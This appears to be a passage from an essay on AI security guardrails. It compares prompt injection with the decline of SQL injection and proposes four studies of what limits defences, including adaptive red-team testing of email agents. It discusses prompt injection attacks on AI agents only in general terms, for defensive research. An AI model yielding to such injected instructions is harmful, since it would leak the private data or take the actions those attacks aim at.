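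If two readers agree on the cause of 60 of 100 incidents and would agree on 20 by chance, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. With that much disagreement, a ranking of causes could change if someone else read the files. It would be better for each reader to list every change that would have prevented the incident, and its cost, so that nobody has to choose one cause.

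Tighter limits on outside connections would probably appear on the list for all five cases, partly by definition, because a leak or a break-in needs a connection to the outside. All five cases also involve very large technology companies, so they provide little evidence about the small firm that switched on an assistant without checking what it could access.

### How SQL injection declined

The decline of SQL injection shows what can happen after engineers have a complete fix. David C writes that these attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults and approaches, and he says SQL injection is now rare in websites.

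Other accounts suggest a slower decline. Prince (2013), in *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks*, reported that injection still topped OWASP's list of web application risks. It had dropped to third by 2021, but Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive* (2021) described it as very much alive, though usually less damaging than before. *Why SQL Injections Are The Cockroaches of the AppSec World*, by the training company Secure Code Warrior, cites scans that found SQL injection flaws in almost one in three newly tested applications over five years. These claims can be compatible, since a newly tested application may be old code that no outsider can reach. New flaws still appear in small products. For example, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw published in April 2025 in a program for managing virus tests.

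The technical fix, parameterised queries, was available in Java's standard database library from 1997, more than ten years before the peak. It worked, but programmers had to know about it and choose to use it.

Safer defaults removed much of that choice. Web frameworks that spread from the mid-2000s generated parameterised queries automatically, so even programmers who had never heard of SQL injection got the protection.

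**Standards and liability** also came before the peak. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the clothing company Guess over a website that the commission said was vulnerable to SQL injection. The card industry's security standard covered injection flaws from 2004. Neither prevented the rise in attacks, but both may have given companies a reason to adopt the better frameworks.

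Dates alone can't determine how much each factor contributed, partly because the number of websites was growing throughout. The factors' shares can also add up to more than 100 per cent. In an invented case with 100 breaches a year, parameterised queries prevent 20 when programmers have to choose them and 80 when frameworks use them by default. Without the queries, all 80 would have happened, because the frameworks would have had nothing safe to use. Without the defaults, 60 would have happened. The queries therefore seem to account for 100 per cent of the reduction and the defaults for 75 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent because preventing those 60 breaches took both factors, so they are counted twice.

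Prompt injection has no complete fix that engineers could make a default. Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's list for language models, told ReversingLabs that the community had been wrong to think careful developers could largely avoid it, as they could SQL injection.

The comparison with SQL injection is closer for guardrails that limit actions. An email assistant could be supplied without access to payroll files or permission to write to strangers, so that a company would have to add these permissions deliberately. The history of SQL injection suggests that publishing such a design would achieve little for years if every developer had to choose it, but that making it the default would reach companies that never read security advice. However, parameterised queries barely reduce a website's usefulness, whereas restricted permissions may prevent work that the company wants done.

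### What each explanation predicts

History can suggest what most limits AI security guardrails, but a fair test needs predictions that could fail. The four tests from growth economics indicate where to look. Each explanation can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one factor.

| Main limit | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing standards | When a specific standard becomes compulsory, successful attacks fall at the companies it covers compared with similar companies it doesn't yet cover | Companies comply, but attacks succeed as often as before |
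| Immature tools | Teams that receive ready-made controls turn them on and suffer fewer successful attacks while completing similar work | Teams leave the controls off because of lost work, or turn them on with no effect |
| Misleading evaluation | Buyers who see adaptive test results choose different guardrails and suffer fewer successful attacks | Buyers make the same choices, or their new choices protect them no better |
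| Organisations | Companies with the same products differ widely in harm, and the difference shrinks when managers assign staff and deadlines | Companies that apply known controls well suffer as much harm as similar companies that don't |
| The technology | Skilled attackers keep succeeding against well-run systems that combine outside text, private data and action | Such a system withstands long adaptive attacks while still doing most of its work |

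Several of these predictions could come true at once, so researchers need to compare how large each effect is and how much it costs to achieve. Before the study, they should decide how large a fall would count as success. Otherwise, a supporter of any explanation could claim that a small improvement confirms it.

### Four studies

#### Staggered introduction of a standard

A large public buyer could require its suppliers to follow a standard for email agents, starting with a group drawn by lot. The other suppliers would follow a year later and serve as the comparison until then. Independent testers would attack both groups before and after the first deadline. If the success rate fell from 40 to 25 per cent in the first group and from 40 to 35 per cent in the waiting group, the estimated effect would be

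(25 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −10 percentage points.

The subtraction removes changes that affected everyone, such as a better model from a common supplier.

Reported breaches would be a poor outcome measure for this study, because a standard that requires logging may cause companies to discover more of them. Breaches are also rare, so the study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent in the share breached each year, with the usual statistical confidence. It would need only about 80 in each group to detect a fall from 40 to 20 per cent in simulated attacks. However, simulated attacks can't show whether real criminals would move to other targets.

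Nobody seems to have done this for an AI security standard. The closest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, where evaluators compared organisations that had chosen certification with those that hadn't.

#### Ready-made controls for randomly chosen teams

A company with 200 teams building agents could divide the teams into four groups of 50. The first group would get preconfigured permissions, data labels and policies. The second would get two weeks set aside for security and a manager responsible for the result. The third would get both, and the fourth would carry on as usual. After three months, testers would attack every agent and measure how much legitimate work it could still do.

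If the ready-made controls helped a lot by themselves, immature tools were probably holding these teams back. If the extra time and clear responsibility helped as much without new tools, the obstacle was organisational. If only the group that received both improved a lot, the company would have to fix the two together. If skilled testers still broke into nearly every useful agent in that group, the technology would be the more likely limit.

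No published trial seems to have assigned controls to development teams in this way. Anthropic's study of approval requests took place in a controlled setting but tested individual users. A trial inside one company would also not show whether small firms would respond the same way, since few of them have a development team.

#### Sealed adaptive tests tied to purchasing

In this study, vendors would submit finished guardrails to an independent laboratory without seeing the attacks in advance. Testers would get the same time and information for each product and could change their attacks as they learned. They would also record false alarms and lost work. Buyers would make a provisional choice based on the vendors' claims. The laboratory would then show its results to a randomly chosen half of the buyers before they signed contracts.

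The difference between the two halves' purchases would show how much the information mattered to buyers. Following both halves for a year could also show whether the better-informed buyers suffered fewer successful attacks. Researchers have done parts of this. The Gray Swan contest let people adapt their attacks to named models, and SecureIQLab has compared commercial products independently, but neither used its results in an experiment with buyers.

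#### Matched comparison of breached and unbreached firms

A matched case-control study would compare companies that suffered an AI breach with similar companies that didn't. Each pair should match in size, industry, and what their AI systems can read and do. Researchers would then compare the controls each company had before the breach. IBM's survey lacks the unbreached companies needed for this comparison.

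Suppose 40 of 50 breached companies lacked a control, compared with 25 of 50 matched companies. The odds of lacking it are 40 to 10 in the first group and 25 to 25 in the second, so the odds ratio is

(40 / 10) / (25 / 25) = 4.

If companies with a particular control report fewer breaches, the control may be preventing them, but careful companies may also have other protections that the researchers didn't measure. Companies with poor logs may be counted as unbreached because they never noticed an attack, which would make good controls look less useful than they are.

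This is probably the cheapest of the four studies, and nobody seems to have published one for AI guardrails. Cyber insurers are well placed to do it if they ask about AI permissions on their application forms, because companies would have answered before knowing whether they would suffer a breach.
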